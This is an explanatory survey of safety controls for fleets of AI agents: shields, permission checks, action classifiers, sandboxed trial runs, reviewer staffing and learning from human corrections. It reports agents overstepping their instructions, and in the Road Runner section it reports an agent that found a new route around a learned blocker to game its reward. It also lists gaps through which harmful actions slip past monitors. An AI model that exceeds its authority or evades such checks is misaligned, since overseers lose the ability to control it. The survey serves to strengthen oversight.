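ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested shields on four simulated maps, with two agents on each. An agent could move in four directions or stay. It received 100 points for reaching its target and lost 1 for a valid move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for hitting the other agent. The agents trained for 1,000 attempts with CQ-learning, a method in which they mostly act independently and take each other into account only when they detect a conflict. The researchers then evaluated them on ten more attempts and repeated the whole procedure ten times.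 These are the averages, with factored shields (several smaller shields that each cover part of the map) for comparison:

| Map | Fewest possible steps | Steps without a shield | Collisions without a shield | Steps with a central shield | Steps with factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 8.7 | 0.4 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 11.0 | 0.2 | 12.1 | 13.2 |
| MIT | 18 | 42.9 | 0.9 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
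| SUNY | 10 | 14.0 | 0.3 | 12.0 | 14.0 |

There were no collisions when either kind of shield was used. The method guarantees this as long as the model matches the simulation, so the result mainly confirms that the software works. Shielding also did not generally make the agents worse at their task, which is more informative. With a central shield, they needed fewer steps on three of the four maps, but ten repetitions are too few to conclude much from a difference of one or two steps.

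Raising the penalty for collisions did not make the shield unnecessary. Under a simpler learning method with higher penalties, agents still had some collisions, and on the MIT and SUNY maps they learned to give up on reaching their targets to avoid the penalty.

### Why a central shield can't cover a large fleet

If each agent has five actions, two agents have 25 joint actions, four have 625, and ten have 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625. For the 1,000 agents in the invented fleet, the number of joint actions would have 699 digits. States multiply too, so ten agents on a map of 100 cells have up to 10²⁰ arrangements, and the shield must have a safe joint action ready for every arrangement it allows.

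ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build a central shield for more than two agents on their maps. They used an ordinary computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, but a more powerful one would not help much because each extra agent multiplies the number of joint actions by five. Even if nothing else grew with the number of agents, a computer 1,000 times as powerful could handle only about four more.

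*Factored shields* avoid this by dividing up the environment. In the two-agent example, one shield could cover cells 1 to 3 and another cells 4 to 6. To move from cell 4 to cell 3, orange requests to leave its current shield and join the other. If the other shield blocks the move, perhaps because blue is in cell 3, orange stays where it is. Its current shield must also keep other agents out of cell 4 until orange has left.

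A factored shield only has to account for the largest number of agents it may contain at once. A shield for up to three agents, each with seven actions (the five ordinary ones plus "join" and "leave"), has 7³ = 343 joint actions. Five such shields have 1,715 in total, compared with almost ten million for a central shield over ten agents.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also tested factored shields on two tasks in which four agents had to cross an open space. In 20,000 training attempts, agents without shields collided 207 times on one task and 14,419 times on the other, averaged over ten runs. Agents with shields never collided, but on the second task they earned less reward than the unshielded agents. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) point out in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* that the method saves little if many agents crowd into the same region.

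Their alternative is a *compositional shield*, in which each agent has its own small shield and relies on guarantees from the others. In their example, ten cars drive in a line, with a person driving the front car and agents controlling the nine behind it. Every second, each agent chooses to brake, accelerate or hold its speed, and the gaps between cars must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. A central shield would have to check 3⁹ = 19,683 joint actions, while each car's own shield has to check only three.

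A first attempt required each shield only to keep a safe distance from the car in front. It failed because no car can stop the car behind from hitting it, and a collision would leave both damaged and out of control. But each car's shield can assume that the car behind will not hit it, because that car's own shield guarantees this. The chain of guarantees starts with the rearmost car, which has no car behind it. In Brorholt and colleagues' two case studies, this approach cut the time to compute shields from hours to seconds, and the agents did not have to communicate once they were running.

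Brorholt and colleagues take a suitable set of guarantees as given, so someone still has to work one out. The chain of guarantees also fails if a car from another company joins the line without a shield.

### What the guarantee depends on

A shield prevents every violation of its rule only if the rule is correct, the model is sound, and a safe action is always available.

The rule a shield enforces may not cover all the harm people care about. For example, a shield that perfectly enforces a rule against deleting folders without a backup would still let an agent overwrite every file in a folder, and the customer would lose the records.

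A *sound* model may leave out details, but it must include everything that could lead to a violation. Suppose a model of the six cells records only the distance between blue and orange and treats every move as successful. With blue in cell 5 and orange in cell 6, it would allow (right, right) because it predicts that the distance will stay the same. But orange is against the wall and cannot move, so blue drives into it. Faulty sensors can cause the same problem by reporting the wrong distance.

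A safe action is easy to find in the grid because agents can stay put, but a car that is already too close to a wall may not have one. The shield can therefore keep an agent inside the winning region only if the agent starts there. If a person takes over the car and hands it back in a dangerous position, the guarantee no longer applies.

Software agents rarely meet all three conditions, because nobody can list every harmful thing that a shell command might do. Some narrower rules can be stated exactly. Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Environments*, describe an agent that prepares tax returns and must not deduct more than half the cost of a meal. They built rules of this kind into the database queries, and enforcing them took almost no extra time on five database systems. They also gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 a trivial rule and asked them whether queries broke it. The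 models scored only 0.4 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are real. Newer models may do better, but there is little reason to use a language model to enforce an exact rule.

Even an exact rule can allow actions that are harmful in combination. Suppose an agent is allowed to see only departmental totals. It asks for the department's travel expenses, which are $48,200, and then for the total without one employee, which is $45,900. Both queries comply with the rule, but together they reveal that the employee claimed $2,300.

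### Permission checks

Most coding agents use permissions to decide which actions need a check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode that sorts actions into three tiers. The agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder without one, because the user can review those edits through version control. A classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The mode also suspends broad permissions that users have granted, such as permission to run any Python command, because they would let an agent bypass the classifier.

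OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses a *sandbox* to separate actions that need review from those that don't. The sandbox is an isolated area where the agent can work with limited files and no network access. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. A separate agent reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

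These rules work only if everything the agent can change without review is replaceable. OpenAI's documentation states that the reviewer does not check routine actions that the sandbox already allows. If a customer's only copy of the tax records were in a folder that the agent may change, the agent could delete them without review.

### Classifiers that judge actions

A classifier for actions has to decide whether an action is dangerous and whether the user has authorised it. Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and keeps out instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. When one agent delegates work to another, the classifier checks the assignment first, because the second agent would otherwise treat it as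 the user's request.

The classifier has two stages, a quick one that leans towards refusing and a slower one that reconsiders whatever the quick one refused. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the slower stage reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, it raised misses from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed code changes does not authorise overwriting their history.

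At these rates, the invented fleet would miss three or four of its 20 harmful actions a day and refuse about 800 harmless ones. Anthropic's system makes the wrong refusals tolerable by telling the agent why it refused an action and letting the agent try another way. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the system hands the decision to the user, or ends the session if nobody is there.

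Published miss rates vary enormously with the test:

| Gate | Test | Missed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real cases of overstepping | 17% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic cases of overstepping | 9.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic attacks through hidden instructions | 0.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |

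Later tests of Claude Code widen the range further. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in a study with 1,053 paid testers, while the testers caught 13.6%. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed attacks to get past the classifier. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. But Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 81% in an independent test with 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. Many of the risky actions in that test were file edits inside the project, which never reached the classifier.

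The companies that sell the gates produced or commissioned all the low figures, and the 81% comes from tasks chosen to be difficult. An operator could not tell from any of these numbers how often a gate would miss harm in their own fleet.

Adding examples to rules can make a classifier more accurate. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) compares classifiers given only a definition of each rule with classifiers also given examples. With definitions alone, the model Perplexity Decider v1.2 detected 86.4% of violations and had a false alarm rate of 1.12%. With examples, it detected 98.5% and its false alarm rate fell to 0.37%. Clef, a more lenient model, improved from 75.0% to 94.1%, and its false alarm rate halved. Writing good examples may therefore be a better use of an operator's time than looking for a better model.

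### Running the action in a copy first

A classifier that reads only the text of a command can't detect harm hidden in the code that the command runs. The command "make clean", for example, follows instructions in a project file. In one project it may delete temporary files, and in another it may delete all the source code. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, therefore built Caper, a gate that runs each command before judging it:

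1. It takes a snapshot of the sandbox where the agent works and runs the command there, with the network switched off.
2. It records which files the command read or changed, what it printed and whether it tried to connect to anything. It condenses this into a short report, typically about one kilobyte.
3. A language model compares the report with the user's request.
4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If not, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

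Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two sets of tasks. SABER has 682 tasks in which carrying out a reasonable request carelessly causes harm. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each of these tasks has a safe twin with the same command but a harmless tool, so blocking the twin is always a false alarm.

| | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
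|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS, which lets the agent undo changes | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The second set of tasks suits Caper, because Wu and colleagues built those tasks around harm that is invisible in the command. The figures for auto mode also come from a different classifier model than the one Anthropic uses. In a fairer comparison, they replaced only Claude Code's built-in check with Caper's, keeping the agent, the classifier model and the rest of Claude Code the same. With Caper's check, 10.0% of the SABER tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% for the built-in one. On YoloFS-Ext the difference was much larger, 6.9% against 62.7%.

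Giving the model a report of what the command did also reduced false alarms. Without the report, Caper's language model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, even though it had the conversation. Asking it to predict the effects cut harm to 3.9% but didn't change how many safe twins it blocked. A weaker model was less useful even with the report. It blocked far fewer safe twins than it did without the report, but a third of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm.

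The YoloFS result shows the weakness of undoing actions. YoloFS shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and lets it reverse them. The agent reversed its changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 33 of the other 36 ended in harm. On SABER, YoloFS did no better than having no check, partly because nobody can take back a password once the agent has sent it.

Caper's language model usually took 3.2 seconds to decide, and the sandbox added half a second to each command it allowed. An agent that takes 200 actions a day would wait about 12 minutes a day. Across the hypothetical fleet, about nine copies would be open at any moment.

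Copying is harder when an agent's work depends on a database, a running program and files that all have to match. If the gate restores the database but not the program, the program may keep using data that no longer exists. Ang and colleagues tested five database systems on creating, changing and comparing many copies, and none completed the test. One system completed 3% of a 1,000-step run and another 17%. The test imitates agents exploring hundreds of alternatives, so it is much more demanding than a gate that needs one copy per action. Ang and colleagues' own tool took 66 milliseconds to save a file system of any size, but 1.46 seconds to save a gigabyte of files and working memory.

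Separate sandboxes can also hide conflicts between agents, such as two agents each deleting a different copy of the same folder. The gate could avoid this by approving changes to the same data one at a time, and by repeating the check if the data has changed since the snapshot.

A tool may also cause no harm in the sandbox but do damage later, either because its behaviour depends on the date or because an attacker designed it to detect tests. Neither set of tasks included such an attacker. Actions in the copy must also have no effect outside it. A gate can send an email to a stand-in server and show the monitor what the agent wrote, but if the command contacts the real server during the trial run, the email goes out before the check is finished.

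## Dividing human attention across many agents

A gate that holds an action for a person works only if somebody is free to review the action. Having one person watch each agent is impractical for most fleets. A thousand agents working around the clock would need 3,000 people in eight-hour shifts. Checking only the invented fleet's 200,000 daily actions, at 30 seconds each, would still take about 208 full-time reviewers. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, describe the same problem with driverless cars that carry safety drivers, where each driver must stay with one car even when it needs no help.

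### Fan-out

*Fan-out* is the number of agents that one person can supervise at the same time. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, estimate it as

fan-out = activity time / interaction time.

Activity time is how long an agent works usefully after an instruction, and interaction time is how long a person spends on the agent each time. If a coding agent works for 30 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, its fan-out is six. A car that needs constant steering has a fan-out of one.

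Interaction time includes working out which agent needs help, remembering what it was doing, deciding what to do and giving the command. Most of this happens in a person's head, so Olsen and Wood could not time it directly. Instead, they measured activity time and fan-out and divided one by the other. Eight people competed for prizes by steering 18 simulated robots through mazes, using the same controls for three types of robot. Fan-out was the average number of robots moving at once:

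| Robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Interaction effort | Fan-out, 22% obstacles | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.5 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Plans a route | 5.1 | 2.9 | 9.1 | 2.7 |

All three robots had the same controls, so interaction effort should be similar for each if the equation is right. Within each set of mazes, the differences in effort between robots were not statistically significant. A smaller screen, which forced people to scroll, raised the effort by 25% to 46%. An operator can therefore increase fan-out with a better interface as well as with more capable agents.

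As fan-out grows, the equation starts to overestimate how many agents a person can handle, because choosing between agents and switching takes longer. When Olsen and Wood slowed down the bouncing robots, fan-out rose from 1.6 to 4.4, but interaction effort also rose, from 2.5 to 3.5. Activity time also depends on trust. People often intervened to redirect the simulated robots before the robots got stuck, even though they could not crash.

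### Choosing which agent to help

Fan-out does not determine which agent a person should help first. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this problem. In its model, *M* people supervise a much larger number of robots, *N*, which share a policy. At each time step, an allocation rule assigns people to robots, with at most one person per robot and one robot per person. A person can steer a robot by remote control or reset one that has failed. The steering also becomes training data, so the allocation rule affects how fast the whole fleet improves.

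The best rule is the one with the highest expected *return on human effort*:

(*M*/*N*) × *R*/(1 + *H*),

where *R* is the fleet's total reward and *H* is the total time people spend helping. The 1 prevents division by zero. Suppose 100 robots and ten people complete 1,000 tasks, worth one point each, with 199 hours of help. The return is 0.1 × 1,000/200 = 0.5. A rule that completes only 900 tasks but needs 99 hours of help scores 0.9.

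This measure does not count the cost of people who are waiting, so hiring ten more people who do no work would double the score. Unless the reward includes damage, the measure counts it only through the time people spend on resets.

Hoque and colleagues' own rule, C.U.R., gives each robot a priority based on three things, in this order:

1. *Constraint violation.* The robot has fallen over or dropped its object, and cannot continue until someone resets it.
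2. *Uncertainty.* Several networks trained on different parts of the data disagree about what to do, which suggests that the robot has few examples to imitate.
3. *Risk.* A trained model predicts that the robot is likely to violate a constraint, so taking over now could avoid a reset.

People who are free go to the robots with the highest priority and stay for a minimum time, so that they don't keep switching.

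Early in training, C.U.R. leaves failed robots waiting and has humans steer working ones, which produces data that improves the policy for the whole fleet. Resetting a failed robot would produce no such data, and the robot would probably fail again soon because the policy is still so poor. In the simulations, this phase lasted between 250 and 2,500 of the 10,000 time steps. A real car stopped on a railway crossing could not be left waiting.

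The simulations had 100 robots and ten supervisors. The supervisors were programs already trained to do the tasks, which were walking on two legs, walking on four legs and handling a cube with a robot hand. Hoque and colleagues compared C.U.R. with four baselines. In one, supervisors only reset robots, but training started with extra demonstrations. Another assigned supervisors at random. Fleet-EnsembleDAgger assigned them to uncertain robots first and failed ones second. Fleet-ThriftyDAgger, which the researchers could test only on the hand task, also used each robot's estimated chance of failing the task.

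C.U.R. had the highest return on human effort on all three tasks, by a factor of up to 8.8. That is the largest gap with any baseline, and it measures performance during training. Hoque and colleagues also tested the finished policies without further steering. C.U.R.'s policies did far better than those trained with resets only, but they completed at most about twice as many tasks as those from the other rules:

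| Rule used in training | Two legs | Four legs | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resets only | 0 | 33 | 70 |
| Random | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| Fleet-EnsembleDAgger | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
| Fleet-ThriftyDAgger | – | – | 4,296 |
| C.U.R. | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |
| Supervisor program, for comparison | 894 | 293 | 21,609 |

Random assignment used about as much supervisor time as C.U.R. and produced a better policy for the hand. Getting corrections at all seems to have mattered more for learning than sending them to the right robots.

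Adding supervisors helped only up to a point. A single supervisor spent all its time on resets, because robots failed faster than it could reset them. On the walking tasks, 50 supervisors did little better than 25, and ten gave the highest return on human effort.

In the physical test, two of the researchers supervised four robot arms that pushed cubes to a target. C.U.R. again did best, but by a small margin. One reason may be that a person can choose between several equally good pushes, so a policy trained on those choices looks uncertain even when the robot needs no help. The formal problem also assumes that people always understand a robot's situation and can switch to it instantly, which leaves out much of the interaction time that Olsen and Wood describe.

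*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) describes a system that gives people more control. A trained predictor alerts a person to watch a robot that may be about to fail, and that person decides whether to take over. The resulting records then train both the policy and the predictor.

### Supervisors who act differently

*IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) deals with supervisors who do the same task in different ways. In its experiment, an obstacle sat in the middle of each arm's workspace. When both routes around it were equally long, one supervisor pushed the cube clockwise and the other anticlockwise. A network that produces a single action tends to average the two, which would send the cube straight at the obstacle.

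Their method gives every possible action a score called energy, *E*, which is low for actions like those of the supervisors. The probability of an action is

π(*a* | *o*) = e^(−*E*(*o*, *a*))/*Z*(*o*),

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Both routes can therefore be likely while the path between them is not. To measure uncertainty, the method trains two such models and compares their probabilities for each action. If both models consider both routes good, the robot does not ask for help.

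With four arms and two people, this method averaged 36.3 successes per trial, compared with 7.0 for Fleet-EnsembleDAgger. Its return on human effort was 0.71, compared with 0.13. But a model of the same type that learned only from the initial demonstrations averaged 20.3 successes, so much of the gain came from the type of model. The method also took 82 times as long to choose an action, adding about half a second, which would be too slow for steering a car.

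Datta and colleagues assume that all the supervisors are nearly optimal. This is reasonable when supervisors choose different routes around an obstacle, but reviewers of harmful actions may disagree because one of them is wrong. If one reviewer allows deletions without a backup and another refuses them, a policy that learns from both will sometimes delete the only copy of a file.

### How many reviewers a fleet needs

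In the earlier example of an invented fleet, the first monitor raises about 2,018 alarms a day, nearly all of them false. At five minutes each, they take 168 hours to review, enough to occupy 21 people for eight hours with no breaks. If a second check reduces the alarms to 116, reviewing them takes 9.7 hours, or just over one person's day. The second check raises fan-out, the number of agents per person on duty, from about 143 to almost 2,500.

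The second check also discards about 1.8 real alarms a day. Catching those would take 158 more hours of review a day, or about 88 hours for each harmful action. At $50 an hour, that is $4,400 per action, which would be worth paying to save a customer's tax records but not to prevent a small billing mistake.

These staffing figures are minimums. If the fleet runs at night and actions can't wait until morning, even 116 alarms a day require three shifts, with each reviewer busy about 40% of the time. At 2,018 alarms a day, 21 reviewers spread over three shifts would face a growing queue, because the seven on duty can review 84 alarms an hour and slightly more than 84 arrive. With eight people on duty, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about three minutes, and with ten, about 20 seconds.

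### When requests arrive together

That formula assumes that alarms arrive independently. Suppose instead that the 116 alarms arrive in four groups of 29, six hours apart, and that one reviewer is on duty. The last alarm in each group waits 140 minutes and the average wait is 70 minutes, although the reviewer has no more work than before. Such a group could result from a flawed update or from a power cut that stops many robotaxis at once.

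Daw and colleagues study this problem for centres that help driverless cars remotely. In the design they consider, a car that approaches a confusing situation sends its data to the centre, which simulates many ways the scene could develop. Different people then choose the car's path in each version. Each request therefore creates a batch of jobs, and the centre needs enough people to start on them immediately.

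Suppose there are always enough people and an average of *a* jobs are in progress. By a standard queueing result, the variance of the number in progress is *a* if jobs arrive one at a time, and *a*(*B* + 1)/2 if they arrive in batches of *B* and their lengths are exponentially distributed. With an average of seven jobs, staffing for two standard deviations above the average takes about 12 people for single arrivals and 24 for batches of 20.

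Daw and colleagues prove that when batch size and staff grow together, the backlog still rises suddenly and then drains, so hiring more people does not smooth out these peaks. Based on how often test cars in California needed help in 2018, they still find that a remote centre needs substantially fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car.

Alarms with a common cause may need only one decision. If 300 agents propose the same bad deletion after an update, a reviewer can withdraw the update instead of reading 300 alarms. But 300 robotaxis stuck at different junctions need help one by one.

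### Reviewers who stop paying attention

The staffing calculation also assumes that a reviewer who spends five minutes on an alarm makes the right decision. Anthropic calls it *approval fatigue* when people approve so many actions that they stop paying close attention. In its study, paid testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

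Having the testers check the commands that Anthropic's classifier allowed would barely have helped. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and testers blocked only six of those, so together they would have caught 89.6% of dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Reviewers in a real fleet may do better than the testers did, since Anthropic sells the classifier and the testers were not protecting their own files. Reviewers may also be more careful if one alarm in seven is real than if almost every prompt is harmless.

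According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had set the agent to run without asking, often because a session could involve hundreds of permission prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but didn't make clear how it would affect the files.

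Clearer descriptions of an agent's actions may help people supervise it, but people still allow many actions they should block. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its instructions, such as reading private messages. The prompts described each action in plain language. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. When a model handled the safer actions and people saw only ten prompts, they blocked 53.9%, so fewer prompts did not lead to better decisions. However, a session took only about 11 minutes, which may be too short for fatigue to matter.

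People who saw all 18 prompts spent about eight seconds on each. At that speed, one reviewer could clear the invented fleet's 2,018 alarms in four and a half hours. An operator who sees an empty queue therefore can't tell whether the reviewers are keeping up or have stopped reading, unless somebody checks their decisions.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites one study in which people rarely noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them. It cites another in which human oversight of agents helped people avoid manipulative web pages, but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

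People seem to engage more when the question is broader. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to approve single actions, but 39% of the agent's plans. Some of the rejected plans were probably turned down for quality, not safety. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which studies how software practitioners oversee agents, recommends letting users rule out a whole approach as well as refuse a single action. In a fleet, ruling out one approach could prevent hundreds of later alarms.

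But people may be reluctant to make broad decisions in advance. A third group in Yan's study set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent later asked about actions beyond its instructions, they approved two-thirds of them. As a result, this group blocked only about 40% of such actions, a smaller share than the people who had set no rules.

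## Training on corrections without weakening the check

The service can train the shared policy on people's corrections and also use them to train a monitor that catches the mistakes the policy still makes. Approvals are weaker evidence than corrections. Testers in Anthropic's study approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, so a service that treated every approval as proof of safety would have learned that those commands were safe.

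### Dataset aggregation

The simplest way to learn from people is to record them doing a task well and train a policy to imitate them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* why this often works badly. The records cover only situations that a competent person gets into. After its first mistake, the policy may be in a situation the records don't cover, where it is likely to make another.

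If the policy chooses the wrong action in a share ε of the expert's situations, and each wrong action adds a loss of at most 1, its total loss over *T* steps can exceed the expert's by up to *T*²ε. For an agent that takes 200 actions and errs in 0.1% of the expert's situations, the excess can reach 40, compared with 0.2 if mistakes did not lead to more mistakes.

*Dataset aggregation*, or DAgger, collects corrections in the situations that the policy itself reaches:

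1. The expert does the task, and a first policy learns to imitate the records.
2. That policy does the task. For each situation it reached, the expert gives the action that would have been right.
3. The new examples join all the earlier ones, and the next policy trains on the whole set.
4. After several rounds, the operator keeps the policy that does best in a separate test.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples. A policy trained only on the expert's laps kept falling off the track no matter how many laps it trained on, because those laps were similar and rarely showed how to recover. With DAgger, the policy almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

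The reason was easier to see in Super Mario Bros., where the expert, a planning program, always jumped well before an obstacle. Its imitator never learned what to do when it was already up against one, and often got stuck there. DAgger added these situations to the training data, labeled with the right action.

In theory, DAgger has a much better bound, roughly *uT*ε. Here ε measures mistakes in situations the policy reaches itself, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, *u* is small. But some mistakes, such as permanently deleting tax records, can't be undone by any expert. In the worst case *u* grows with *T*, and the guarantee is then no better than for plain imitation.

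In DAgger's basic form, the policy's own actions take effect and the expert's answers are used only for training. This works for a simulated kart, which is put back in the middle of the track if it falls off. Where mistakes are irreversible, the correction has to come before the action, as it does at a gate. When agents share a policy, as in the experiments by Hoque and colleagues, one correction can train the whole fleet.

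### Blocking catastrophes in video games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person check an agent's actions before they took effect while the agent learned by trial and error. They wanted the agent never to take a *catastrophic* action, even at the start of training. An action is catastrophic if the person considers it unacceptable under any circumstances.

The person watched a slowed-down game. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person sent a safe one to the game instead and replaced the agent's reward with a penalty. The system recorded every situation, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate those decisions. They set its threshold low enough to avoid misses, which meant more false alarms. The Blocker then took over from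 the person permanently, and the agent trained for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Outcome with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the agent's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 with no oversight |

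Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Blocking did not appear to slow learning, and blocked agents scored better than agents that were penalized but not blocked. In Pong, the same Blocker stopped every catastrophe by agents of other designs, including one that had previously earned rewards for causing them.

The failure in Road Runner is more instructive for a fleet. The agent can raise its score by dying at a precise moment, because it then repeats part of the first level, where it scores more than it would on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way, which was to run along the very top of the screen to the corner and wait there for the Coyote to catch it. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The Blocker probably failed because this position looked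 unlike its training examples.

Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames. The retrained Blocker cut the average death rate by a factor of 20, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, but not to zero. The agent would keep searching for gaps in the Blocker as long as dying still earned it reward.

### How much labelling harder tasks need

The time a person spends on labelling is

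*C* = *t* × ρ × *N*,

where *t* is the time per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and *N* is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, *t* was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and *N* was 120, for a total of about 20,000 observations and a little over four hours.

Pong took little labelling because an untrained agent constantly tries catastrophic actions. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, ρ rose to about 100,000. If training had started with such an agent, teaching the Blocker one very simple rule would have taken 110 days of labelling. Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year for Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the agent can die by walking off ledges in many rooms, because an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge.

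The invented fleet has a ρ of 10,000. To collect 120 harmful examples, people would have to label 1.2 million actions, which the fleet produces in six days. At 30 seconds each, this would take one person 10,000 hours, or about five years. Labelling only the first monitor's alarms, at five minutes each, would take about 1,120 hours, but the examples would not include the kinds of harm that monitor misses.

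Corrections can also stop an agent from producing useful examples. In Space Invaders, an agent that had been penalised for shooting the left barrier stayed to the left of it and rarely went near the other two barriers. Waiting for examples involving those two would have taken an estimated 70 hours, so the researchers started some games with the agent in the middle or on the right. An operator could do the same by giving practice agents folders that have no backup.

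Saunders and colleagues suggest other ways to reduce the human labour needed. For example, agents could seek out catastrophes early, perhaps in simulation, and people could explain why an action is catastrophic as well as blocking it. The system could also call a person only when the agent nears an unfamiliar situation, but it would then have to recognise every new kind of danger as unfamiliar.

### What later work added

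Some later methods train on the replacement action as well as the decision to block. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a system by Hilleli and El-Yaniv in which a classifier trained on human interventions detects unsafe situations. When it detects one, a safe policy trained on human demonstrations takes control. The safe policy's actions go into the shared store, and the learning agent trains on them too.

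*UniIntervene++* (2026) covers several successors. HG-DAgger lets the person decide when to take over, while ThriftyDAgger requests help when a situation seems new or risky. HIL-SERL stores each correction twice, with the demonstrations and with the agent's ordinary experience. RLIF treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, so it can learn from people who notice trouble but are poor at fixing it. That suits a reviewer who can tell that a deletion is wrong but doesn't know another way to free disk space.

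*UniIntervene++* itself proposes giving most of the supervisor's work to a second agent, which decides when to intervene, what to do instead and when to hand back control. This agent learns alongside the policy, and a person can still take over. The method saves labour, but because the second agent learns from the same experience as the policy, it may develop the same blind spots.

### Crediting the right action

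A gate can corrupt the training data simply by working. Suppose agent 802 proposes deleting the folder of tax records and the gate moves the folder to cheaper storage instead. The disk now has room, nobody complains, and the service assigns a reward of 1. What the policy learns depends on what the service stores:

| Stored record | What the policy learns |
|---|---|
| Delete, reward 1 | Deleting this folder is a good idea |
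| Move, reward 1 | Moving it is a good idea, but nothing about deleting it |
| Move, reward 1, and refused proposal to delete, penalty −1 | Moving it is better than deleting it |

An agent produces the first record if it logs its own choice and later observes the result. Training on this record wrongly makes the policy more likely to propose the deletion, and the effect is stronger when the gate's replacements are better. The gate should therefore record both the proposed action and its replacement, and the service should attach the result to the one that ran.

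ElSayed-Aly and colleagues credit the environment's reward to the joint action that actually ran and apply a separate penalty for a changed action. Saunders and colleagues replace the reward for a blocked action with a penalty, which also keeps the blocked action from getting credit for the reward its replacement earned.

A penalty can still be too small if the policy learns from what happens afterwards. Suppose a refusal subtracts 1 point, and the agent then earns 5 points from the healthy disk that the gate's replacement action produced. If the service credits those later points to the proposal, proposing the deletion earns a net 4 points. In their penalty-only comparison, Saunders and colleagues avoided this in Pong and Road Runner by making the penalty larger than any total the agent could earn. They could not do this in Space Invaders because the version they used limited every reward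 to +1 or −1.

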